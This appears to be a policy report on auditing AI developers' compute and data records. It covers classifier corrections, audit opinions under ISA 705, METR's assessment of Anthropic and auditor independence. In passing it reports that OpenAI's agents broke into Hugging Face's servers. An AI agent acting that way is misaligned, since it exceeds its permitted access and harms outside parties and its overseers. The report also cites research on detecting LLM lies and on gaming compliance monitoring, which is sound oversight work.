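An AI classifier could label every job in the ledger, which would remove the sampling error but leave the classifier's own mistakes. Suppose one labels 20% of logged hours as capabilities research. Its sensitivity is 0.95, meaning that it correctly labels 95% of the hours that really are capabilities research. Its specificity is 0.90, meaning that it correctly labels 90% of all other hours and mistakes the remaining 10% for capabilities research. The share it reports is therefore:

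reported share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the estimated true share of capabilities research is (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.85, or 11.8%. The classifier labeled 18.2 million hours as capabilities research, and about 8 million of them were something else. Most compute in this ledger isn't capabilities research, so even a modest false-alarm rate mislabels many hours.

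Under a cap of 15% of logged hours, the classifier's figure would suggest a breach, but the corrected figure would suggest compliance. The correction is only as reliable as the two accuracy figures, though. If the specificity were 0.94 instead of 0.90, the corrected share would be 15.7%, over the cap. Experts would have to review about 860 randomly chosen non-capabilities items to measure a specificity of 0.90 to within two percentage points. With 200 items, the margin would be about four points. If the classifier reported 8%, the formula would give a negative share at a specificity of 0.90, which would indicate that at least one input is wrong.

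The correction applies only to the total and doesn't identify which labels are wrong. It also assumes that the classifier is as accurate on the audited ledger as it was on the test items. A classifier trained on one company's code may do worse on another's, so each audit needs its own test, using items from the audited ledger.

### What the interval covers

An upper limit of 7.9% accounts only for chance in the selection of the sample, not for reviewers' mistakes or disagreements about what counts as an error.

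| Source of uncertainty | Example | Does a larger sample reduce it? | What the auditor can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Another 150 draws might contain three errors or nine | Yes | The projected error and its upper limit |
| Measurement | Reviewers miss a fifth of wrong labels | No | The reviewers' or classifier's tested accuracy, and a corrected figure |
| Definition | A project makes a model both safer and more capable | No | A separate figure for each reasonable definition |

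Suppose that, besides the six clear errors, nine draws came from projects that count as capabilities research under only one of two readings of the criteria. The projected error is 4% (upper limit 7.9%) under the reading that favours the developer and 10% (upper limit 15.4%) under the other. It would be better to publish both results and have the developer and the regulator settle the definition before the next audit. Publishing 7% as a compromise would be wrong, because neither reading gives that figure.

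Disputes like this are likely while AI developers' claims remain vague. *From Claim to Check*, a 2026 conference paper, tested 61 claims from 16 public disclosures by 12 AI model developers. Its reviewers could directly verify 21% of the claims using only the information released with them. Ambiguous wording was one of the main obstacles.

Someone also has to decide which end of an interval to use. When taxpayers estimate a figure from a sample, the IRS, the US tax authority, generally wants them to use the 95% one-sided limit that benefits them least. A regulator could do the same for a 15% cap on research by requiring the upper limit, not just the estimate, to be below the cap. If 13% of 300 draws from the fleet's capacity were research, the upper limit would be about 16.2% and the developer would fail. With 1,500 draws and the same 13%, the limit would be about 14.4% and the developer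 would pass. This would give the developer a reason to pay for a larger sample and to keep records that are quick to check.

### How much access and data an audit needs

More draws and deeper access to each job both cost money, so an auditor has to balance them. Research on audits of AI models suggests that the right balance depends on the question. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied the number of queries each auditor could make, how much of the audited model's internal calculation it could see, and the size of its network, which was their measure of its compute.

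In the first task, the auditor estimated the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller auditing networks, while more access to the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small effect of access makes sense because an average depends on the model's outputs, which the auditor could already see.

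The second task was to detect when a developer had reported the model's answer to a different question. Goyal and colleagues scored this on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, no matter how many queries it made. Seeing the model's raw score for each answer added 0.08 on average, and two of the three internal layers added a further 0.06 and 0.05.

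Access and data could partly replace each other in the third task, detecting lies by large language models:

| What the auditor had | Average score |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no internal layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.98 |

These scores are for the kind of lie the auditor had trained on. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 on that kind to 0.67 on other kinds, which is a good reason to retest an AI classifier on each new ledger.

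None of these tasks involved a compute ledger, so the figures don't show how many jobs an auditor should check. But the first two results suggest that, for ledgers too, an auditor needs to sample more jobs to estimate the rate of ordinary labeling mistakes. If the labels might be deliberately false, the auditor should examine each job's code and output more closely, because thousands of false labels could all look plausible.

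### Auditing the same company repeatedly

Regular disclosures mean regular audits, and the auditor has to decide how to treat a series of results. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, simulated a company that reports a rate in each of 12 rounds. In the rounds it audits, the auditor compares the reported rate with a verified one and raises an alarm if they differ by more than chance would explain:

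alarm if difference > 1.96 × √(m(1 − m)/n)

Here m is the reported rate and n is the number of records behind it. For a rate of 50%, the auditor can detect a difference of about 3.1 percentage points with 1,000 records but only 9.8 points with 100. The auditor would therefore detect an overstatement of five points in the larger sample but miss it in the smaller one. When the simulated auditor also objected to any report based on fewer than 500 records, it caught this kind of small-sample overstatement at the first audit. However, it would also object to a report from a company that had few records for a legitimate reason. A compute auditor can avoid this problem by setting the sample size instead of leaving it to the developer.

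Repeated tests also produce more false alarms. If each audit has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, an honest company that goes through four audits has about a 19% chance of at least one. The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence each time, which for four audits means replacing 1.96 in the formula with about 2.50. With this change, the simulated auditor took an average of 4.2 rounds, up from 2.7, to detect an overstatement that varied around 4.5 points. If each round were a quarter, the delay would be about four and a half months. A steady overstatement of five points took no longer to detect.

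The simulated company had a considerable advantage because it knew in advance which rounds the auditor would check. An auditor who has to skip some periods should choose them at random and keep the choice private until the developer has filed its report.

Repeated samples are more informative when the auditor combines them. If the auditor found two errors in 150 draws each quarter, the upper limit on the error rate would be 4.2% for any one quarter but 2.4% for the year, based on eight errors in 600 draws. Similarly, if the auditor found no errors in 30 projects from each of 26 fortnightly disclosures, combining the 780 projects would reduce the limit from 9.5% to about 0.4%, provided the auditor tested all of them and drew each sample independently. The annual limits apply to the average over the year, which can be low despite one bad quarter, so the auditor should publish the separate results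 as well.

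## Which opinion to give when records are partly reliable

If more sampling and corrections still leave a doubt that could matter, the auditor has to choose among a qualified opinion, an adverse opinion and a disclaimer, which accountants call modified opinions. ISA 705, the international standard for making this choice, covers company accounts, but its two criteria suit any record. The choice depends on whether the auditor found a misstatement or had too little evidence to tell, and on whether the problem affects one part of the record or much of it.

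The AUASB, Australia's auditing standard-setter, shows the choice in a table, simplified here:

| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The record is misstated | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor can't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

If the problem isn't material, the opinion stays clean.

Under IRBA's *ISA 705 (Revised), Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report*, a problem is pervasive if it extends beyond specific parts of the accounts, affects a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concerns a disclosure that is fundamental to users' understanding. The newest national version, IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), has the same three tests. CPA Ireland, an accountants' professional body, mentions 50% or more of an account balance in its explanation but adds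 that the decision is entirely the auditor's judgement.

The earlier sample of 150 hours with six errors was inconclusive, so it belongs in the bottom row of the table. The auditor should qualify the opinion if the doubt concerns one category of work, but a disclaimer is more suitable if it concerns labels across the whole ledger.

ISAE 3000 follows the same logic but calls the result a conclusion instead of an opinion. Under this standard, auditors who can't get enough evidence may also withdraw where the law allows. In a limited-assurance report, an auditor gives a qualified conclusion by stating that "nothing has come to our attention", "except for" the problem.

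### The basis paragraph and emphasis of matter

When an auditor modifies an opinion, the report gets a new heading, such as "Qualified Opinion", and a matching "Basis for Qualified Opinion" section that explains why, according to Ciferi's guide. ISA 705 requires the auditor to state the amount of a misstatement if practicable, but only the reasons when evidence is missing. An auditor who disclaims an opinion must still describe any material misstatement they know about, so a company can't use missing logs to keep a known error out of the report.

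An auditor writes "except for the effects of" after finding a misstatement, and "except for the possible effects of" when evidence is missing.

An emphasis of matter leaves the opinion clean. The auditor uses it to draw attention to something that the company has disclosed correctly and that readers need to notice. Suppose a developer changed its conversion ratio in August, so that each newer chip counts as three H100s instead of two, and explained the change in its statement. The ledger is right under the criteria, but anyone comparing it with the previous quarter could misread it, so the auditor points to the explanation. If the developer hadn't disclosed the change, the auditor would have to consider a qualified or adverse opinion, and couldn't use an emphasis of matter as a milder substitute.

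### Missing logs at one site

Suppose the example developer rents 4,096 H100s at one site. The cloud provider replaces a storage system and loses the scheduler logs from 6 July to 30 August 2026. The developer's staff fill in the ledger for those weeks from project plans, which show the chips serving customers the whole time. Eight weeks on 4,096 chips comes to 5.5 million H100-hours, or 6% of the 91 million in the ledger.

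The auditor should first look for other evidence. Customer billing records might show enough replies to account for 5 million of those hours, which would leave a gap too small to matter. If the billing records don't separate this site from the others, the auditor has to qualify the opinion. A qualified opinion is enough because nobody has shown that the entries are wrong, and the problem affects one site and a small share of the hours.

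A short version of the report might read:

> **Qualified opinion.** In our opinion, except for the possible effects of the missing logs described below, the company's compute statement for 1 July to 30 September 2026 is correct, in all material respects, under the published criteria. The company could not give us scheduler logs for one rented site from 6 July to 30 August 2026, and we found no other sufficient evidence of what the site's 4,096 chips did during those eight weeks. The gap affects 5.5 million of the 91 million H100-hours reported, or 6%, and we treat errors above 5% as material. The largest training run that could fit in the gap is about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, or about 2 × 10^25 FLOP at 50% utilisation with 8-bit numbers. The entries for the other 85.5 million hours remain reliable. We estimate that 1.3% of those hours are in the wrong category,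 and we are 95% confident that the true share is below 4.2%.

The last three items go further than ISA 705 requires. They are worth adding because a regulator who reads only that some logs are missing can't tell whether those logs could have covered a short experiment or the training of a frontier model. Here, the higher estimate is above the EU threshold.

Gaps elsewhere in the fleet can make this worse. Adding the 3 million unexplained hours from the earlier reconciliation brings the developer's unaccounted-for total to 8.5 million hours, enough for 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP even at 40% utilisation. The auditor should publish this combined figure too, since a developer can train one model across several sites.

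The right opinion also depends on what the developer claimed. If its statement had been "We trained no model above 10^25 FLOP this quarter", the missing logs would leave the entire claim in doubt. The auditor should then disclaim an opinion, even though 94% of the ledger is sound.

### Errors in every category

For an adverse opinion, the auditor needs evidence that the record is wrong. Suppose 27 of 150 sampled hours are in the wrong category. The errors affect every category, including research and customer service, because teams used different versions of the labeling rules. The projected error is 18%, or 16.4 million hours. The auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is at least about 13%, which is more than twice the materiality limit.

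A qualified opinion would be misleading here because "except for" implies that the rest of the ledger is reliable, and no category is. The total of 91 million hours may still be right, since mislabeling a job doesn't change its hours. But ISA 705 doesn't let an auditor combine an adverse opinion on a set of accounts with a clean opinion on one part of them in the same report. If a regulator needs the total, the developer should present it in a separate statement, and the auditor should report on that statement separately.

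### Logs that anyone could edit

Suppose that 40 engineers can change any entry in the ledger and the database keeps no history. The auditor checks 150 hours against the scheduler's logs and finds no errors. This is weak evidence that the ledger is accurate, because the same 40 people can also edit the logs and could have made them match.

The auditor would have to disclaim an opinion unless they can find evidence that the engineers couldn't alter. They haven't found a misstatement, which an adverse opinion requires, and the doubt applies to every entry, which is too broad for a qualified opinion. Meters on each server might provide some of that evidence by supporting the total number of busy hours, but they wouldn't show what most of the jobs were for.

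Poor controls don't always lead to a disclaimer. If the developer had deposited nightly hashes of its logs with an outsider, the auditor could rule out later edits. But if a developer starts doing this in October, the hashes can't rule out edits made before then to the records for July to September. Some developers may therefore get a disclaimer in their first audit even though they did nothing dishonest.

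Companies can also cause the shortage of evidence by refusing access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference if a company does this without adequate justification, and they cite ISA 705 as a precedent. But under ISA 705, a refusal leads to a qualified opinion, a disclaimer or the auditor's resignation, not an adverse opinion, because a refusal doesn't show that the record is wrong. A regulator could still treat the refusal as a breach of its own rules.

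### A sound ledger and weak data records

The compute ledger and the data provenance record can warrant different opinions. Suppose the ledger passes every test, but the developer has no evidence of where it got the text in 70 of its 200 sources. Those 70 sources include every kind of data and hold 6 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens. A single opinion on "the company's records" would have to combine the results for a reliable record and an unreliable one.

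ISAE 3000 allows separate conclusions on separate aspects of a subject. The auditor can give a clean opinion on the ledger and disclaim an opinion on the provenance record, preferably with both on the first page so that the developer can't advertise only the clean one. The auditor and developer should agree on this division before the work starts. Otherwise, the developer could wait to learn which parts had failed and then ask for separate opinions.

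The two records aren't completely independent, though. Some of the 6 trillion tokens might be synthetic data from one of the developer's own models. If a model with 100 billion parameters generated all 6 trillion, doing so took 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which would raise the example model's total from 9 × 10^24 to 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP. The ledger's hours would still be right, but the auditor couldn't confirm that the model was below the EU threshold.

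### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The closest real case is an assessment that METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published on 5 November 2026. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from using AI to do the research. METR's staff worked with Anthropic on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

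METR saw a great deal. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes its list, which includes:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models
- training-compute metrics in many areas
- data on how efficiently Anthropic's algorithms used compute
- headcount, staff surveys and spending on AI agents
- internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously

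METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff on a wide range of topics, excluding the most sensitive. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. Two Anthropic researchers met METR often, collected data and commented on the analysis.

In return, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report. METR kept the right to publish its overall conclusions, and to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR submitted about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, along with the detailed description of the data METR had seen.

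METR dealt with the redactions by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of the report. METR says this table, or an explanation elsewhere in the text, covers every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. But it concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

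METR still estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate from benchmark scores alone was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Infobae reports METR's estimate as around 80%, with a lot of uncertainty.

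The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. METR also saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. That concern is reasonable, but it applies more to research methods than to totals such as quarterly chip-hours, which would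 reveal much less about how to build a better model.

### Why METR's report isn't an assurance opinion

In December 2025, the accounting firm Insight Assurance issued an assurance opinion on the security controls of the platform METR uses to test models. The opinion appears in METR's *System and Organization Controls Report*.

| | METR on Anthropic | Insight Assurance on METR |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | METR's own questions about the pace of progress and its causes | METR's written assertion about the design of its controls on 1 August 2025 |
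| Basis for judgement | METR's interpretation, which it calls subjective | Published criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants |
| Result | An estimate with a wide range | A clean opinion, "in all material respects" |
| Stated gaps | Evidence that METR couldn't discuss | Amazon's controls, and whether METR's own controls worked in practice |
| Intended readers | The public | METR, its partners and others with enough knowledge of such reports |

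METR's report is more informative in one respect, because it gives a number and a range while the accountants give only a standard phrase. But two accounting firms examining METR's controls would test the same assertion against the same criteria, whereas another evaluator studying Anthropic could ask slightly different questions and reach a different answer without either evaluator being wrong. METR's staff also disagreed among themselves, and the report gives the view of most of those who worked on the project.

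Redaction also differs from missing evidence under ISA 705. METR had seen the redacted material, so the redactions didn't weaken its conclusions. Financial auditors also publish almost none of their evidence, and they don't qualify their opinions for that reason. Readers accept this because auditors follow public standards, regulators can inspect their files, and courts can hold them liable. METR's readers have less protection, so the redactions are a bigger problem for them. The information that Anthropic never gave METR is closer to what ISA 705 means by missing evidence. An auditor would have to decide whether it was important enough to require a modified opinion.

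METR used Anthropic's compute figures to explain the pace of progress. In an assurance engagement on a compute ledger, the auditor would instead start by checking whether those figures were complete and correct.

METR has made this distinction before. Its post *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that nobody should consider METR to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, and describes its work on those models as informal pilots or research collaborations.

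A future auditor could copy METR's table of missing evidence and also give an opinion on the redactions. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of a 2025 report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Brundage and colleagues describe a METR analysis in which similar access let METR comment publicly on whether a company's redactions were reasonable. Readers still wouldn't see the evidence, but they would know whether an outsider thought the company had a good reason to withhold it.

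### Who chooses and pays the auditor

All of these opinions are worth little if the developer can buy a clean one. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, makes this objection to licensed private auditors of the kind California's SB 813 creates. Scholl compares them with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if one agency wouldn't give a package the top rating, AAA, the bank could go to a more compliant agency.

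The US government had certified the agencies, but that didn't help much. An agency that refused lost business immediately, while any penalty for an inaccurate rating came years later and was never large enough to threaten the firm. Scholl gives the more recent example of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange whose accountants faced a fine of just $745,000. He adds that customers may not demand strict AI audits, because much of the harm from a bad model would fall on other people.

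The comparison between auditors and credit rating agencies is persuasive about incentives but less so about the work. A credit rating is a forecast, so an agency can blame a bad one on later events. An opinion on a compute ledger concerns the past, and a second auditor can check it by testing the same entries. That should make a false clean opinion riskier for the auditor who gives it, but only if someone has the power to order a second audit.

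Brundage and colleagues propose such a body, modelled on the PCAOB in the US. It would hold auditors to government-approved standards and could revoke their accreditation. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom promotes the licensing idea that Scholl attacks, also thinks government oversight is essential. He told CNBC (2026) that without it, evaluators that depend on large AI companies for revenue could start "rubber-stamping". Scholl sees the same danger, but the two disagree about whether a licence would be enough to prevent it.

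Rotating auditors reduces their reward for pleasing a client, because they will lose the client anyway. US rules require the lead audit partner to step down after five years, and EU rules generally require listed companies to change audit firms after ten, with some extensions. AI developers change much faster than that, so shorter terms might make sense, but each new auditor would need months to learn how a ledger works.

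Brundage and colleagues would also require waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit. Other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. With so few frontier developers, a specialist auditor might find it hard to stay below that limit, so it may have to be higher for AI audits.

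Under pooled funding, developers would not pay their auditors directly. The money could come from insurers, a regulator's fund or a levy on the industry. A levy of one cent per H100-hour of capacity would raise $1 million a quarter from the example fleet, roughly the minimum cost of an AAL-2 audit. A levy on capacity is safer than one on logged hours because developers couldn't reduce it by leaving jobs out of the ledger.

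Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular payment model, because there is little evidence about which works. They wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. As of October, Anthropic was directly paying for one group of embedded evaluators, from Accenture. According to CNBC, Anthropic wrote on its blog that funding should eventually come from "pooled or government sources".

METR shows both the value and the limits of refusing payment. It takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers, according to METR's description of its funding. It has published unwelcome findings, including that the AI research part of an Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR, May 2026). In November, it found that the public version of a later risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's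 *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But METR uses free tokens from the companies and, more importantly, needs their permission to see anything. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften their findings to keep that access. Pooled funding wouldn't solve this unless the law also guaranteed access.

A regulator could go further and assign auditors at random. Scholl objects that this would remove the competition that is supposed to make auditors improve their methods. That loss matters more for tests of model safety, which are still developing quickly, than for a ledger, where written criteria determine what counts as an error and the regulator can set the sample size.

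**Publication rights** would be easier to introduce than any of these and could start with the next contract. METR's agreement guaranteed that METR could publish its conclusions and disclose that redactions existed. An auditor's contract should also guarantee publication of the type of opinion, the basis for it and, if the auditor resigns, the reason. Listed companies in the United States have to announce a change of auditor within four business days and file a letter in which the former auditor agrees or disagrees with their explanation. A similar rule for AI developers would make it much harder to replace an auditor who was about to qualify an opinion.

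### The dismissals at OpenAI

Independent auditors also need employees to feel able to talk to them. In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI development hub.

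Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that he believed he was really fired for warning about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He understood this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Both accounts are in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). The researchers also wrote in their letter that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

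OpenAI disputes this. It says an investigation found that all three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what their letter describes. It denies that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and says it has never dismissed anyone for that. Its statement, printed in the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, also commits the company to embedding outside assessors. OpenAI hasn't published the evidence from its investigation, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

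Whichever side is right, the dispute could leave auditors with less evidence. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If engineers won't explain what their compute jobs were for, the auditor may have no other evidence for the ledger's purpose column, and may have to qualify or disclaim the opinion. Before an audit starts, the developer and the auditor should agree in writing on what staff may disclose, to whom and through which channel. That would protect engineers who follow the rules and make a real leak easier to identify.

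### Does a qualified opinion count as compliance?

After an auditor decides whether a record is reliable, a regulator has to decide how to respond. If a law requires only that a developer have an audit, even an adverse opinion satisfies it. If a law accepts only clean opinions, a qualified opinion could be very expensive for the developer, which gives the developer more reason to pressure the auditor.

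Existing rules tend to be strict about partly reliable records. The US Securities and Exchange Commission generally doesn't accept accounts if the auditor has qualified the opinion over missing evidence or accounting methods, so a listed company has to fix the problem. Under the EU's carbon-market rules, if a verifier can't confirm an emissions report as satisfactory, the authority makes its own conservative estimate, and the company may have to pay for more emissions than it produced.

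The carbon-market approach would suit a limit on compute. The regulator could assume the worst about whatever the auditor couldn't verify and check whether the developer would still comply. In the case with missing logs, 8.5 million of the developer's 100 million hours of capacity were unverified. Suppose capabilities research is capped at 15% of capacity. If the developer reported 6%, the worst case is 14.5%, leaving sampling error aside, and the regulator could accept the qualified opinion. If it reported 13%, the worst case is 21.5%, and the developer hasn't shown that it complied.

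A developer can fail to show compliance without having broken the cap, and the penalty should reflect that. For a first gap in the logs with an innocent explanation, a deadline for better logs might be enough. If the same site loses its logs again the next quarter, the regulator could count all of the site's hours as capabilities research until the developer fixes the problem.

Regulators should respond to a disclaimer more firmly than its neutral wording suggests. If a disclaimer had no consequences, a developer that had exceeded its limit would be better off keeping records that nobody could check than keeping good ones and getting an adverse opinion. The law should therefore make reliable record-keeping itself a duty. The regulator could then penalise a developer for keeping logs that anyone could edit, without having to prove what the chips did.

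## Reporting errors without alleging misconduct

An auditor who finds a training run listed as customer service knows that the label is wrong but usually doesn't know why. Under ISA 240, the international standard on fraud in audits of company accounts, a misstatement counts as fraud rather than error if the action behind it was intentional. The revised standard, which applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, keeps that test.

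An error rate doesn't show whether a wrong label was accidental or deliberate. If one engineer picks the wrong item from a menu and another mislabels a job to keep it out of the research total, a reviewer who checks both jobs against the criteria will count two wrong labels. Many audit bodies call both errors, so anyone who publishes an error rate needs to state whether "error" includes deliberate mislabeling.

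### How the European Court of Auditors reports

The European Court of Auditors counts a payment from the EU budget as an error if it broke the conditions for payment. According to its *2024 EU audit in brief*, this applies whether a company, a national government or the European Commission made the mistake. The error rate can include fraud, because a fraudulent claim also breaks the conditions, but the auditors don't need to know what anyone intended to calculate it.

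For 2024, the Court estimated that 3.6% of the spending it audited was in error, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6% to 4.6%. The whole interval is above the Court's 2% materiality threshold. About 69% of the audited spending was in areas with a material level of error, so the Court considered the problem pervasive and gave an adverse opinion. It gave separate opinions on the accounts, on revenue and on the EU's pandemic recovery fund, which pays governments for reaching agreed targets instead of reimbursing their costs.

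The figures for 2025 came out in October 2026. The Brussels Times' *The devil in the details* gives the opinions and the amount audited. CaleaEuropeană.ro's Romanian report *Curtea de Conturi Europeană cere UE să își facă temele înaintea următorului* details the recovery fund and the suspected frauds.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Clean | Clean |
| Revenue | Clean | Clean |
| Budget spending | Adverse, 3.6% in error | Adverse, 3.8% in error |
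| Amount audited for that rate | €167.9 billion | €130.8 billion |
| Recovery fund | Qualified, errors in 6 of 28 payments | Qualified, errors in 9 of 37 payments |
| Suspected frauds reported | 19 | 17 |

The rise from 3.6% to 3.8% is small compared with the width of the 2024 interval, so it could easily be chance.

The European Court of Auditors' *Annual report on the EU budget* (2025) uses a biogas plant in France to explain why an error isn't necessarily waste. The company that received the EU money skipped a required market consultation and gave the construction contract to a firm in its own corporate group. The Court called this a clear case of a potential conflict of interest and counted an error, but the plant is in use. Spending that follows every rule can also be wasteful, as with a port whose planners paid too little attention to how much freight it would handle.

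The European Court of Auditors has no mandate to investigate fraud and doesn't design its audits to find it, but its auditors must report any suspicion, according to its *Our activities in 2025* (2026). They report to OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, and in some cases also to the European Public Prosecutor's Office. The Court's president, Tony Murphy, told the European Parliament that the Court has no discretion and sends OLAF every suspected case, according to The Brussels Times' *Annual audit of errors in EU spending starts discharge procedure in the Parliament*.

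Even the number of suspected frauds is easy to misread. The Court's FAQ mentions 19 suspected frauds in 2024 "among the 812 transactions we audited", but the two figures cover different years, so dividing one by the other, which gives 2.3%, does not produce a valid fraud rate. Of the 19, 15 came from the audit of 2023 spending, three from the audit of 2022 spending and one from a separate performance audit. At the time of publication, the audit of 2024 spending had produced seven suspected frauds.

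### How the press turned errors into misappropriation

The European Court of Auditors' press releases, such as *Errors in EU spending persist while debt burden increases*, state that the error rate does not measure fraud, inefficiency or waste. Some journalists have misreported its meaning anyway. The rate for 2021 was 3%, and EU Reporter's *Billions of euro of EU funds misspent in error, fraud cases up* said that more than €5 billion had been "misappropriated", although it attributed most of the errors to complicated rules.

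In October 2026, the Bulgarian site Таралеж made a larger mistake. Its article *ЕС изхарчил погрешно 3,8% от годишния си бюджет* put the irregularities in recovery spending at €45.4 billion, which is everything the fund spent that year. Further down, the article correctly reported that nine of the 37 payments broke the rules and that the error rate doesn't measure waste, but someone who read only the beginning would miss this.

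In *KORREKTUR/Rechnungshof warnt*, the German news agency dpa-AFX mistakenly multiplied 3.8% by total spending of €176.3 billion to get €6.7 billion. The Court had audited €130.8 billion, so its estimate comes to about €5 billion. The audited amount is smaller mainly because the Court leaves out advance payments until the Commission has cleared them. The press release, at least as CaleaEuropeană.ro reported it, gives the €176.3 billion but not the €130.8 billion, so journalists could hardly have known to use the smaller figure. An auditor can prevent this mistake by putting the audited amount in the same sentence as the rate.

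According to The Brussels Times' *Auditors flag 3.8% spending errors as EU budget delivers science, recovery reforms*, the Commission, as the audited organisation, highlighted the clean opinion on the accounts when it announced the 2025 results. The Commission correctly added that an error "does not automatically mean fraud or waste", and said that it and the member states had taken €9 billion of preventive and corrective measures.

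The Commission also estimates error rates itself. For 2025, it put the rate for regional development and employment funds at 2.3%, while the Court found 6.6%, according to Antena 3's *CCE*. The Commission attributes the difference to the two bodies' mandates, and the Court thinks the Commission's figures are probably too low. For programmes that reimburse costs, the Commission also estimates a final rate below 2% after corrections. That rate and the Court's 6.6% cover different spending at different stages, but someone who saw them side by side might conclude that one of the bodies was lying.

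### Missing documents in the US and the UK

US federal agencies report improper payments, meaning payments they shouldn't have made or made in the wrong amount. They must also count payments they can't verify because documents are missing or inadequate. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, put the total for fiscal year 2024 at about $162 billion. Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, accounted for about $31 billion of this. Nearly 80% of Medicaid's improper payments were counted because of insufficient documentation, so many of them may have been correct.

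The GAO has separately estimated fraud at $233 billion to $521 billion a year, using data from 2018 to 2022. That is more than the improper payments for 2024, partly because agencies don't estimate improper payments for every programme. An error rate may therefore overstate wrongdoing by including honest mistakes, or miss much of it by leaving out areas where it occurs.

In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions estimates fraud and error in benefits from the same random samples of claims. It counts an overpayment as fraud if the claimant didn't meet the conditions for the benefit, could reasonably have been expected to know that this affected the payment, and loses some or all of it after the review. For 2024–25, the department estimated that it had overpaid 3.3% of benefit spending, or about £9.5 billion:

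- 2.2% through fraud
- 0.7% through claimants' mistakes
- 0.4% through officials' mistakes

The government's auditor has qualified the accounts of the department and its predecessors every year since 1988–89 because of fraud and error. The qualification excludes the State Pension, where the rate of fraud and error is low.

The British method gives more information than a single rate, but its "fraud" label rests on a reviewer's judgement of what somebody knew, not a court's finding. A compute auditor who copied it would have to judge the state of mind of a few engineers whose colleagues could easily identify them. It seems better to publish the cause of each error and leave the question of intent to an investigator.

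The three systems treat a missing document very differently:

| | Missing documents | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| European Court of Auditors | Count as errors | Refers suspected cases; publishes their number but no rate |
| US federal agencies | Count as improper payments | The GAO makes a separate estimate |
| UK benefits | Can count as fraud if a claimant stops cooperating with the review | Estimated in the same sample as error |

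Payments without supporting documents made up 19% of the EU's estimated error for 2025, according to Eunews' *MFF 2028–2034* (2026). Without them, the error rate would have been about 3.1% instead of 3.8%. Ineligible projects and costs made up 51% of the error, and breaches of procurement rules 26%.

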